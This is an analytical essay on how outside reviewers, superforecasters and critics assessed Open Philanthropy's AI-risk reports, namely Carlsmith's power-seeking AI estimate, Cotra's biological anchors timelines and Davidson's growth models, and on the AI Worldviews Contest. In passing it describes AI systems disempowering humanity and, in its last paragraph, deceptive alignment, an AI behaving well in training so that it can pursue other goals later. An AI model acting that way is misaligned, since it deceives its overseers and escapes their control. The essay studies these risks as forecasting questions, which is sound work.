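The survey of the 21 superforecasters included an added question about the multiple-stage fallacy. It asked whether the product of a forecaster's answers was much higher or lower than a direct estimate of the total probability.

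The superforecasters first answered alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could work as a team and challenge one another, and other superforecasters added their own judgments. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023. The published medians use everyone's last forecast, so they may cover more than the original 21 people. They differ from the medians in the public spreadsheet, which has the forecasters' initial solo answers.

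| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median of the reviewers who answered | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 2.75% | 1% |

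The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that APS systems would arrive and be hard to align, but they were far more confident that people would avoid a catastrophe. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%.

Their overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their medians. This could be more evidence of the multiple-stage fallacy, but it could also result from multiplying medians. Suppose three people answer two questions. One says 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median answer to each question is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%, but two of the three people gave answers that multiply to 9%. The effect can also go the other way, as it did among the twelve reviewers, whose medians multiply to 9%, about three times their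 median total. Detecting the fallacy would require comparing each person's product with the same person's direct estimate. The added question asked for this comparison, but the published medians don't include the answers.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about AGI. They gave it a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, although they had given APS systems 80%. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to explain the gap. If AGI did arrive by 2070, the superforecasters saw a 6% chance that an out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together, these forecasts imply a risk of about 2.4% by 2200, compared with their 1% for power-seeking AI by 2070.

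Carlsmith disclosed two corrections he made to the public spreadsheet after discussing them with Good Judgment. One forecaster had given two sets of answers, for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them because they were distorting the median. The original data also listed 0.01% as another forecaster's answer to several questions, but the written review didn't support that number. Carlsmith replaced these entries with "No answer", "Well below .5%" and similar descriptions. Both changes seem reasonable, but it would have been better for someone other than Carlsmith to decide what an unclear reviewer had meant.

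### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith wrote that the superforecasters had changed his mind somewhat but not heavily. He had read at least some of their written arguments, which hadn't moved him much. Without persuasive arguments, he wasn't sure how far to defer to their numbers, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does.

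In his footnotes, he was more critical of his own position. He noted that if higher probabilities from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him at least a little less worried. He also suspected that much of the skill in forecasting lies in weighing considerations, which forecasters may do well without being able to explain how. If so, forecasters who wrote unpersuasive reviews could still have made good forecasts, which weakens his main reason for keeping his view. He did become somewhat more sceptical of that view, and said this was partly because market participants and academic economists were reluctant to expect explosive growth.

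He was least willing to defer on the last premise, since whether losing power would be a catastrophe is largely a question of ethics. That is fair, but replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% raises the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about high-impact failures and disempowerment, which are the kind of claims that forecasters try to judge. One reader asked what the superforecasters had written to justify such low numbers on those two premises.

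Carlsmith compared himself to experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a similar exercise in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast long-term dangers between June and October 2022. The experts there had kept their higher estimates after debating superforecasters, and Carlsmith concluded that superforecasters generally reach lower numbers than he does even when they engage with the arguments in some depth. One participant disagreed, saying that there was barely any arguing in their group and that most of the superforecasters hadn't engaged with the arguments in any depth. Another suspected that many forecasters had treated Carlsmith's own estimate, which the tournament's documents mentioned, as the upper limit of respectable opinion. If so, their low numbers were not entirely independent of his. These complaints are about the tournament, not the Good Judgment project,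 where every forecaster at least had Carlsmith's report to review.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This gives little reason to trust either group over the other, though it tests only short-range forecasts. The disagreement is not limited to Carlsmith's report. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study of 22 people who disagreed about AI, the worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

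### The rise above 10%

Carlsmith had revised his 5% estimate a year before the superforecasters finished. In a May 2022 note in the report, he raised it to above 10% without giving a reason or crediting a reviewer. He left the six original probabilities unchanged, so readers can't tell which of them he had changed his mind about. He thanks Soares, Garfinkel and many others in the acknowledgements, but for help with earlier stages of the project.

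The best clue to why Carlsmith raised his estimate is in his replies to Soares. Soares had argued that an AI capable of a trillion dollars of damage could probably also disempower humanity, and Carlsmith answered that he had been thinking for a while about raising his probability of disempowerment for this sort of reason. Raising it from 40% to 80%, with his other probabilities unchanged, would bring the total to just over 10%. Nothing he published with the new estimate confirms that he made this change, and "for a while" suggests that the idea didn't start with Soares.

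When Carlsmith published the superforecasters' results in October 2023, he compared their 1% with the 5% in his original report. His updated estimate was more than ten times theirs. He gave no new figure to show how much their results had changed his view.

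## What did outsiders do with the public drafts, spreadsheets and code?

Cotra's biological anchors report came with the files needed to recalculate its forecast, and several readers did so. Cotra released the draft in September 2020 through a short post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk.

Cotra wrote in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) that Open Philanthropy had not officially published the report because it might edit the text substantially after hearing from more people. In October 2025 the report was still marked as a work in progress, and no finished edition seems to have replaced it.

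In December 2020 a moderator copied the post to another forum with Ajeya Cotra's permission and warned that she might not check the comments, but nobody left any. The LessWrong post got much more attention, and more than 100 later posts and comments link to it, some from 2026. Cotra also explained the model to Filan (2021) in the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Still, many people probably know the report second-hand. LessWrong's printed book of its best writing replaced the report with Scott Alexander's shorter blog post about it, *Biological Anchors* (2022).

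### How the model works

Cotra's model compares the computation needed to train a transformative AI with the amount somebody could afford. It has five steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a transformative model would do while running. Cotra chose about $10^{16}$ operations for each second of human-like thought. That is ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for artificial networks being less efficient.
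2. Estimate the computation needed to train that model with the methods of 2020. Cotra did this in six ways, which she called anchors.
3. Give each anchor a weight and combine them into one probability distribution.
4. Forecast how fast computation gets cheaper, how fast better algorithms reduce the amount needed, and how much somebody will be willing to spend.
5. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount. Because the requirement is uncertain, this gives a probability for each year.

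For three of the anchors, Cotra used this formula in the second step:

$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times KP^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the $10^{16}$ operations per second from the first step. $P$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), which she put at about $3 \times 10^{14}$. $K$ and $\alpha$ describe how much more data a network needs as it grows, so $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of tries it needs at the task. $H$ is the effective horizon, or roughly how many seconds of thought go into one informative try.

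A network learning to answer customer service calls may have a short horizon, because much of its task is learning to produce a sensible next word. Learning to do what humans evolved to do over whole lifetimes might require attempts that each last years. Cotra called $H$ her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Going from a second to a year multiplies the training computation by about 30 million.

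The table shows Cotra's best guesses. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Weight | Median operations needed in 2020 | Better algorithms halve this every | Limit on the total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what a brain does during childhood | 5% | $10^{28}$ | 3.5 years | 100 times |
| Short horizon | formula, with short tries | 20% | $10^{31}$ | 3 years | 100 times |
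| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 3 years | 1,000 times |
| Medium horizon | formula, with longer tries | 30% | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 2 years | 1,000 times |
| Long horizon | formula, with very long tries | 15% | $10^{38}$ | 2 years | 10,000 times |
| Evolution | what all animal brains did since the first neurons | 10% | $10^{41}$ | 2 years | 100,000 times |

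The weights add up to 90%. The other 10% is for the possibility that no amount of computation would have been enough with the ideas of 2020.

A Python notebook handles the second and third steps, and readers can change the size of the model, the horizons and the weights. A template spreadsheet handles the trends, with readers entering their own forecasts for prices, spending and algorithms, including separate algorithm figures for each anchor. Cotra filled in best-guess, conservative and aggressive versions herself. Ought, a research organisation, connected the notebook to its forecasting platform so that people could see one another's inputs.

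Cotra had spent most of her time on the distribution of training computation. She called the forecasts of the three trends "much more tentative and unstable" and strongly encouraged readers to make their own.

### The reviews in the folder

Open Philanthropy collected reviews of Cotra's report in a public folder. Her colleague David Roodman wrote what may have been the most technical one in April 2020, five months before the release. It didn't appear in the folder until around September 2022, after Cotra had revised her forecast, so people debating the draft couldn't read it for the first two years.

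Roodman mainly objected that Cotra averaged frameworks that contradict one another. He argued that if they all measure the same quantity, the correct method is to multiply their probability distributions, which favours values to which no framework assigns a very low probability.

Suppose that one framework puts the requirement at $10^{31}$ operations and another at $10^{38}$, each with a standard deviation of two powers of ten. Averaging them with equal weights leaves two separate peaks and an overall standard deviation of about four powers of ten. Multiplying them gives one peak, at the power

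$$\frac{31/2^2 + 38/2^2}{1/2^2 + 1/2^2} = 34.5$$

The standard deviation is then only 1.4 powers of ten, so the resulting distribution is much narrower than either framework's, and it centres on a value that was not the most likely under either. Roodman wanted Cotra to ask what could reconcile the frameworks rather than apply the formula mechanically.

Several readers thought that Roodman had misunderstood the anchors. They saw the anchors as rival hypotheses about what the first transformative AI will be like, so the short-horizon and long-horizon hypotheses can't both be true. This seems right, and it makes averaging the better method. Roodman also proposed modelling two levels of training at once: a single network learning, as an animal does while growing up, and researchers searching for better designs, as evolution did. This proposal doesn't depend on how the anchors are interpreted.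 Another researcher suggested a similar idea, in which people need only 10 to 100 full training runs to find a good design. A commenter estimated that this would give a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2035.

Other reviewers focused on the horizon. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, reported that technical reviewers had so far found Cotra's treatment of task type the most contentious part of the analysis. Some of them thought that most or all of the important tasks would take less compute to learn than she assumed. Karnofsky agreed that she was erring on the conservative side.

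Jennifer Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, written in April 2022, won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. Lin gave reasons to doubt that the network designs of 2022 would scale up to AGI. She also questioned the evolution anchor, because nobody knows how to specify a set of designs for an artificial evolution to search. One reader thought the disagreement came down to intuition, with Lin giving something like a 50% chance that such a search would fail and Cotra 10%. Another critic pointed out in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines* that an artificial evolution would also need a simulated world to evolve in, which could take far more computation than storing text or running a simple video game.

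Cotra does not appear to have published point-by-point replies to these reviews, as Davidson did for his reports.

### From 2050 to 2030 with the same model

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also reviewed the power-seeking report, thought Cotra's draft was the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, he compared the draft to a climate model, which he considered a better basis for forecasting than extending the trend in past temperatures. He thought even people who disagreed with Cotra could use her framework. For example, someone who expects a shortage of data to hold AI back can enter a higher requirement and a slower rate of improvement. Kokotajlo therefore wanted everyone to start from some version of Cotra's model instead of averaging its answer with others.

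Years later, Kokotajlo recalled changing each parameter in the spreadsheet to the value he thought more accurate. His median came out at about 2030, compared with Cotra's 2050 or so. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could produce either date, people didn't admit that they started with an intuition and chose the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions. He readily agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and that intuition still played a central role in his own forecasts.

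Marius Hobbhahn documented the same exercise better. For *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Hobbhahn modified Cotra's notebook and spreadsheet, published the new versions and listed the changes.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
| Computation halves in price every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
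| Size of the model compared with the brain | 10 times | about a third |
| Weight on lifetime and short horizon | 25% | 34% |
| Weight on medium and long horizon | 45% | 52% |
| Weight on genome and evolution | 20% | 4% |
| 10% chance by | about 2032 | about 2025 |
| 50% chance by | about 2052 | about 2036 |
| 75% chance by | about 2085 | about 2052 |

Hobbhahn said he had collected his disagreements before he knew which way they would move the forecast. The slower fall in prices supports this, since it makes transformative AI arrive later. He also published an aggressive version, with a median of 2032, and a personal estimate of 2041 that allowed for wars, pandemics and other things outside the model. By December 2023 he thought the aggressive version had been closest. He warned that he might have modified the code incorrectly. He also warned that the dates are for when somebody could afford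 to train the AI, which might be up to four years before it affected the economy.

Yudkowsky was right that the model can't settle whether to believe 2030 or 2050. But Hobbhahn's list shows exactly which quantities he and Cotra disagreed on, and people can check some of them within a few years, such as how fast algorithms improve. The size of a transformative model compared with a brain and the weight that evolution deserves can't be checked that way, so the freedom to adjust them is a problem.

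In 2026 a commenter made a more pointed version of Yudkowsky's argument. He or she suggested that social pressure had perhaps more or less determined Cotra's date, and that if she had assumed faster progress in algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to keep the answer reasonable. The commenter noted that her later revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her. Alexander replied that he had looked into this and come to believe it less, because Cotra had so little research on algorithms to choose from. The commenter answered that she had plenty of other inputs to adjust. Nobody can tell from the files whether she would have accepted a different date, because they record only the choices she made.

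### Barnett on uncertainty and hardware

Matthew Barnett, another forecaster, praised the report for letting people build their own models on top of it. But in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022), he made two objections to the part Cotra had worked on least.

Barnett's main complaint was that Cotra entered the trends in prices, algorithms and spending as single guesses with no uncertainty, although her distribution for the required computation covers more than 20 powers of ten. He concluded that her final probability distribution was too narrow and shouldn't change anyone's mind by much. He still thought, as he had before 2020, that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away.

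He also thought Cotra's hardware forecast was too optimistic. She expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years for 50 years, although halving had taken about 3.5 years in the previous decade. She had considered this slowdown but gave some weight to the faster and much longer trend before it. Barnett gave an 80% chance that her hardware milestones would come later than she forecast, and suggested similar caution about algorithmic progress, since researchers need hardware to test their ideas.

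One commenter accepted Barnett's point about uncertainty but drew the opposite conclusion, that it should raise the probability of AGI by 2030, because wider uncertainty makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. The commenter also suggested that specialised chips might make computation for AI get cheaper faster than computation in general.

Someone from the chip industry supported Barnett. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. If both trends continued, one factory would cost as much as the world's annual output by about 2080. Another commenter pointed out that factories' productivity had risen along with their cost, and they went on to discuss lithography machines in some detail. The thread gave Cotra specialist criticism of an important input without her having to find a specialist, though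 it doesn't show whether she used it.

Barnett had more success with Karnofsky, who had written that every way of running the analysis pointed to transformative AI this century. Barnett noted that the median in Cotra's conservative version is right at 2100. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Karnofsky conceded that his wording had been unclear and said he had meant that Cotra tried many approaches, not that nobody could use her framework to get a later date.

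### Yudkowsky's essay and Karnofsky's answer

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He didn't think the amount of computation done by brains or by evolution was much help in estimating how much an AI would need. He also expected researchers to find new approaches that would make the calculation irrelevant, much as aeroplanes went from impossible to possible in the early 1900s. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people had decades to find something better, so AI should arrive sooner than Cotra's median.

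He was equally critical of how the report presented its uncertainty. He thought a long, careful document with many alternative calculations would make readers more confident in the result, however many caveats it contained. In his view, the right response to so much uncertainty was to discard the analysis.

Karnofsky published *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* later that month. About half of it is quotations, which he used to avoid misrepresenting anyone. He argued that Yudkowsky was attacking an assumption the report doesn't make, that transformative AI will come from the machine learning of 2020. Cotra asks when people could build it that way if they found nothing better, so a better method would only bring the date forward. Karnofsky developed this argument in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he said he agreed with most of the specific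 criticisms he had heard and still found the method useful.

This is a good defence against the charge that Cotra ignored new methods, but if the calculation only limits how late AI is likely to arrive, it provides little evidence against earlier dates. Karnofsky admitted that someone who expected AI soon for unrelated reasons had no need to change their mind because of the report. This defence also fits poorly with how he had presented the report four months earlier. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he gave the report's probabilities as more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055, and said that his own best guesses were similar. Readers could easily have taken those numbers as a forecast of when AI would arrive.

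Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He later argued, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, that views like Cotra's had wrongly controlled funding.

### What Cotra changed in 2022

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% two years earlier) and 60% by 2050.

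In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Ajeya Cotra moved her forecast for transformative AI earlier, mainly because AI might not need to do as much as she had assumed to be transformative, training on short tasks might be enough, and AI had progressed surprisingly fast. A reader commented that she had left out DeepMind's research on its Chinchilla language model, which counted in favour of later dates.

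According to Karnofsky's account from a year earlier, some technical reviewers had asked for the change on short tries. They may well have influenced Cotra, since she attributed the update largely to more thinking and conversations with people, and less to events. She moved in the opposite direction from Barnett. Her new median was closer to Yudkowsky's view of the date, but she kept the method he wanted her to abandon. No recorded change can be traced to a particular critic.

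### The input that was most wrong

Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He concluded that Cotra had been right about most of the difficult questions, including that AI would improve mainly through more computation, but that her date was probably about 20 years too late. The main cause was that she underestimated algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

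Alexander took his comparison from John Crox, who in 2025 checked the forecasts against Epoch AI's measurements and projections. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation, which combines the amount of computation used to train a model with the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead. Their forecasts of prices and companies' willingness to spend were close, but they left out the trend towards longer training runs.

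Effective computation must grow a trillionfold to get from GPT-3's $10^{23}$ operations to $10^{35}$, which is close to the median for the medium-horizon anchor. If it grows by a factor of $g$ each year, this takes $\ln 10^{12} / \ln g$ years.

| Assumptions | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective computation | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson's forecasts | 1.3 times | 3.6 times | 22 |
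| The same, but prices halve only every 3.5 years, as Barnett suggested | 1.3 times | 3.3 times | 23 |
| The same, with Hobbhahn's rate for algorithms | 1.5 to 1.7 times | 4.3 to 4.7 times | 18 to 19 |
| The same, with Epoch AI's rate for algorithms | 3 times | 8.3 times | 13 |
| All of Epoch AI's rates | 3 times | 10.7 times | 12 |

This is much simpler than Cotra's model, in which spending can't keep growing so fast once it becomes a large part of the economy. That is partly why her median is later than the 2042 implied by the first row. But in the table, the error about algorithms accounts for nine of the ten years between the results using the forecast's rates and Epoch AI's. Barnett's correction to hardware accounts for only about a year.

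Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate because researchers can work directly on a well-defined benchmark but not on a transformative AI that nobody has built yet. Her argument was reasonable, but the adjustment made her estimate less accurate.

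Even the unadjusted 68% would have been much too slow, shortening the 22 years only to 18. Alexander attributes this to algorithms improving at very different speeds on different tasks. By 2019 researchers had found most of the easy improvements for a task like AlexNet's, while models at the frontier had much more room to improve.

Cotra also set limits on the total savings from algorithms. For the medium-horizon anchor, they could cut the requirement by at most a factor of 1,000. If algorithms cut the requirement threefold each year, they would reach that limit in a little over six years. Someone who corrected the speed in the spreadsheet but not the limit would still have got a date that was too late.

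The horizon, which reviewers had argued about most, turned out to matter less. Alexander thought early 2026 models had ruled out a horizon of seconds and that one of years was unlikely, so the extremes roughly cancelled out and the middle anchor alone would have given nearly the same date. But he plays down the differences between the anchors a little too much. The medians for short and long horizons are seven powers of ten apart, or about 13 years of growth at the rate Cotra expected. The reviewers were right that the horizon could matter a great deal, even though Cotra's errors happened to offset one another.

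### Who had questioned it?

Cotra wrote in her draft that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She expected many readers to want to change her numbers.

| Reviewer or critic | Main objection | Opinion of the algorithm forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | averaging contradictory frameworks | none in his published summary |
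| Technical reviewers, as reported by Karnofsky | treatment of task type | not reported |
| Lin | network designs and the evolution anchor | none in the contest judges' summary |
| Yudkowsky | the whole method | expected new approaches to make it irrelevant |
| Barnett | single guesses for the trends; hardware | too certain, and perhaps too fast |
| Kokotajlo | training requirement too high | might be too slow |
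| nostalgebraist | everything depends on hardware getting cheaper | based on one paper and too little work |
| Hobbhahn | several inputs | too slow |

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist came closest to explaining why this was a problem. He thought Cotra's complicated model depended on one or two inputs, and that she had spent her time on the wrong ones. He mainly meant Moore's law, the long trend of steady improvement in computer chips, and mentioned algorithms almost in passing. Kokotajlo worried that the requirement would fall faster than Cotra projected. Hobbhahn changed the rate at which it fell, using two more years of evidence than Cotra had, but his best guess was only about as fast as the rate in the AlexNet result she had started from. He reached 2036 largely by changing other inputs.

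Some readers noticed the error, but nobody on this list corrected more than a fraction of it. The published accounts of the commissioned reviews don't mention it. The readers who noticed it had no official role, and Cotra helped them by publishing her reasoning, her spreadsheets and a frank account of what she hadn't studied. A confidential review by two or three experts might also have missed the error, especially if they were experts on brains.

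It would be unfair to blame a reviewer in 2020 for not knowing the right rate of algorithmic progress, since Cotra knew of only two systematic attempts to measure it, and one mostly predated modern machine learning. But a reviewer could have asked for a range instead of a single rate. Barnett and Hobbhahn both made this complaint in 2022, and Alexander thinks a formal analysis with ranges might have identified algorithms as a crucial input. Cotra did test conservative and aggressive assumptions, but still gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the median forecast in 2026.

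Yudkowsky's essay is harder to score. Alexander found that no new approach had yet replaced the one Cotra described, and that progress had been about as smooth as she expected. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before 2050, either because existing methods would work sooner than expected or because somebody would find a better one, and he looks right about that. His criticism would have led a reader to a better date, but he didn't say which number in the spreadsheet to change.

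### Davidson's models

The code for Davidson's reports has attracted less public discussion. There seems to be no public account of what Harry Mallinson checked or found in the code for the explosive growth report.

Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds builds on Cotra's model. Alexander describes it as an update that allows for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Crox recalculated the date in 2025 with Epoch AI's figures and got 2030. The model was the same, so the 13-year difference comes entirely from the inputs. A code review like Mallinson's can find a formula that doesn't do what its author intended, but it would not have found this problem, because a program with the wrong growth rate still runs without errors.

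## Did Open Philanthropy report and act on reviewers' disagreements fairly?

Readers without time for the reviews depend on someone else's summary. Karnofsky gave one in *AI Timelines*, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 7 September 2021. He wrote that, in his view, the "most important century" hypothesis "seems to have survived all of this", and that he now believed it more strongly than before. The hypothesis is that advanced AI could make this century the most important in human history. He disclosed in the piece that he was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, which had produced many of the reports.

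"All of this" referred to several years of trying to find a fatal flaw. He and his colleagues first talked to AI researchers and economists, but couldn't state the arguments precisely enough for anyone to refute them. They then wrote the reports and commissioned the reviews, which he linked in a footnote.

Karnofsky did tell readers, in a parenthesis earlier in the piece, that some reviews had "significant points of disagreement", but that none seemed to show a report contradicting a clear consensus of experts or literature. He also argued in the piece that no field of experts studies these questions. Without such a field there is hardly any consensus to contradict, so this test is easy to pass.

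Growth economics comes closest. Cotra wrote in her report that most economists don't consider even 6% annual growth plausible this century, a passage Barnett later quoted in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Those economists probably weren't picturing AI that could replace every worker, so the growth report doesn't flatly contradict them. But Karnofsky could have mentioned that two of the economists he had just cited as reviewers thought explosive growth very unlikely.

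Karnofsky is franker in the footnote than in the sentence it supports. He says that nobody had reviewed Roodman's paper or a report on past AI forecasts, though much of Roodman's analysis reappears in the growth report, which did have reviewers. He also says that the brain report dates from before Open Philanthropy planned to publish reviews. He links to reviews of Cotra's draft, though Roodman's review wasn't among them yet.

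In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Grilo and Holm (2022) checked the piece as outsiders. They judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports, and that Karnofsky's probabilities were reasonable given what the reports said. Their finding about the reviewers is somewhat reassuring, but those reviewers could still have thought a report was wrong.

### nostalgebraist against Davidson

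In 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist doubted that many experts would enter the FTX Future Fund's contest for essays that might change its views on AI. He argued that Open Philanthropy had already asked experts for criticism, and that the criticism didn't seem to have changed anyone's mind.

He quoted Karnofsky's sentence and went through the reviews in the footnote. He judged all three reviews of the semi-informative priors report strongly negative, by which he meant that someone who agreed with them wouldn't use the report's reasoning to make decisions in the way Karnofsky advocated.

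For the growth report, he counted five reviewers who had read the final version, one more than Davidson lists. Two of them, Aschenbrenner and the forecaster Ege Erdil, found little to disagree with. The other three were academic economists. He thought Jones's and Vollrath's reviews were strongly negative, and he named the third economist as Paul Gaggl, who accepted that growth could be very high but doubted that it would last. He thought the reviews of Cotra's draft were mostly less critical.

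He wanted the Future Fund to give an example of a critical review that had changed the mind of somebody now working there, and to explain why these reviews hadn't. Otherwise, he wrote, entrants would be guessing at what might persuade the judges. He included himself, since he had strong objections to some of the reports but couldn't tell which objections would matter to someone who found the reports convincing.

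Davidson replied that the passages from Halpern and from Hájek and Strasser concerned the estimate's precision, not whether it was too high or too low. He also thought nostalgebraist had made the reviews sound more negative than they were, and quoted praise from Halpern and from Jones, who had called the growth report balanced and admirably clear.

He accepted that Jones and Vollrath disagreed with him, but pointed out that he had published a response to each review and asked what further explanation nostalgebraist wanted. He valued the reviews because he no longer had to fear "completely missing a big consideration". He now knew why some experts disagreed and felt able to defend his position against theirs.

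### What the reviews support

Much of this dispute comes from failing to separate whether an author considered everything important, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether the conclusion is right. A reviewer can think an author considered everything important and still find the reasoning unsound, or accept most of the reasoning and reject the conclusion. The table separates these three questions for the disputed reviews and for Korinek's.

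| Reviewer | Was something important missing? | Was the reasoning sound? | Did the reviewer accept the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern | yes, how to use the forecast in decisions | not the reliance on one probability | as reasonable as any other single estimate |
| Hájek and Strasser | no major omission in the passages quoted | too precise for such vague inputs | wanted a wider range |
| Hanson | yes, the model left out too much detail | better for medians than for early dates | distrusted the low percentiles |
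| Jones | little, since Davidson had covered his main argument | not the extrapolation from past growth | no, "very unlikely" |
| Vollrath | yes, consumer demand and people working less | partly, for productivity | no, about 0% for output |
| Korinek | yes, whether the output is for humans or AIs | doubted the knife-edge argument | expected that human output might grow only modestly |
| Gaggl | how long the growth could last | broadly | yes, at least for a time |

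Davidson's case is strongest for Halpern and for Hájek and Strasser, who did not say whether the estimate should be higher or lower. But he didn't mention Hanson's review, which almost anyone would consider negative.

Davidson's claim about missing considerations also needs some qualification. Vollrath raised both of his main objections when asked what the report had left out, and Davidson told Halpern that he had probably missed some factors. The reviews show that Davidson heard and answered several of the missing arguments, though not that the drafts were complete. Answering those arguments is useful even when nobody changes a probability.

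nostalgebraist's test was about decisions, so it matters how Karnofsky used the reports. His own forecast gave transformative AI a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The priors report gives 8%, 13% and 20%, so he clearly hadn't taken his numbers from it. He used Davidson's two reports to argue about the burden of proof. From the priors report he concluded that nobody should be too surprised if transformative AI came soon, and from the growth report that economics gives no good reason to rule it out this century.

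Hanson's objection is a serious problem for the first of these conclusions, because "soon" means the early dates for which he trusted the model least. Halpern's objection is less of a problem. As nostalgebraist said, someone who agreed with Halpern would stop basing decisions on a single estimate of 8%. But Davidson's worked example of Halpern's decision rule showed that this person might spend more on AI safety as a result.

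Someone who agreed with Jones or Vollrath would stop expecting explosive growth, but could still believe that this is the most important century. In this piece Karnofsky defined transformative AI, without mentioning growth, as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". Korinek's example of the two trading islands fits that definition.

"Survived" is defensible if it means that no reviewer found a flaw that Karnofsky considered fatal, but it poorly describes what the reviewers concluded. Karnofsky also didn't explain which reviews had made him more confident or why the negative ones hadn't made him less confident. Davidson's published replies provide only part of the explanation, because they give Davidson's reasons for not changing his mind, not those of Karnofsky, who was helping to direct the money.

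### The AI Worldviews Contest

Karnofsky agreed that the discussion of these ideas was too small, homogeneous and insular, and acknowledged that experts with devastating counterarguments might find the subject too silly to bother with. He proposed making the hypothesis better known so that more of them would attack it, citing Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one.

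In March 2023, after the Future Fund's collapse, Open Philanthropy tried paying for criticism through the AI Worldviews Contest. The contest had two questions: how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe was if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges, who included Open Philanthropy employees, disagreed widely, with answers ranging from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second.

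Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions and awarded six prizes totaling $225,000, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. According to one disappointed entrant, five of the six winning essays were about the risk from AI and only one was about when it would arrive.

One winning entry argued from financial markets. People who expect to be far richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. Rates hadn't risen, so either AGI isn't close or markets are badly wrong about it. Several commenters were surprised that the entry won, because they thought investors obviously weren't thinking about AGI. Barnett also doubted that expecting transformative AI would raise rates, since investors excited by AI might lend more and push rates down.

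Another winner argued that evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden leap in AI's abilities. On this view, humans leapt ahead because they became able to pass a lot of knowledge from one generation to the next, and AI training has no comparable step still to come. A critic answered that the worry had always been about systems at or above human level, so facts about how weaker systems are trained didn't settle whether it was justified.

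"*Dissolving* AI Risk", another winning essay, combined forecasters' answers in a way that favours low totals. Critics said an ordinary average of the same answers gave a risk of 9.7%, and that the method wrongly treated the stages of the argument as independent. The other winners included an essay on deceptive alignment (the possibility that an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later) and one that estimated the risk from reference classes.

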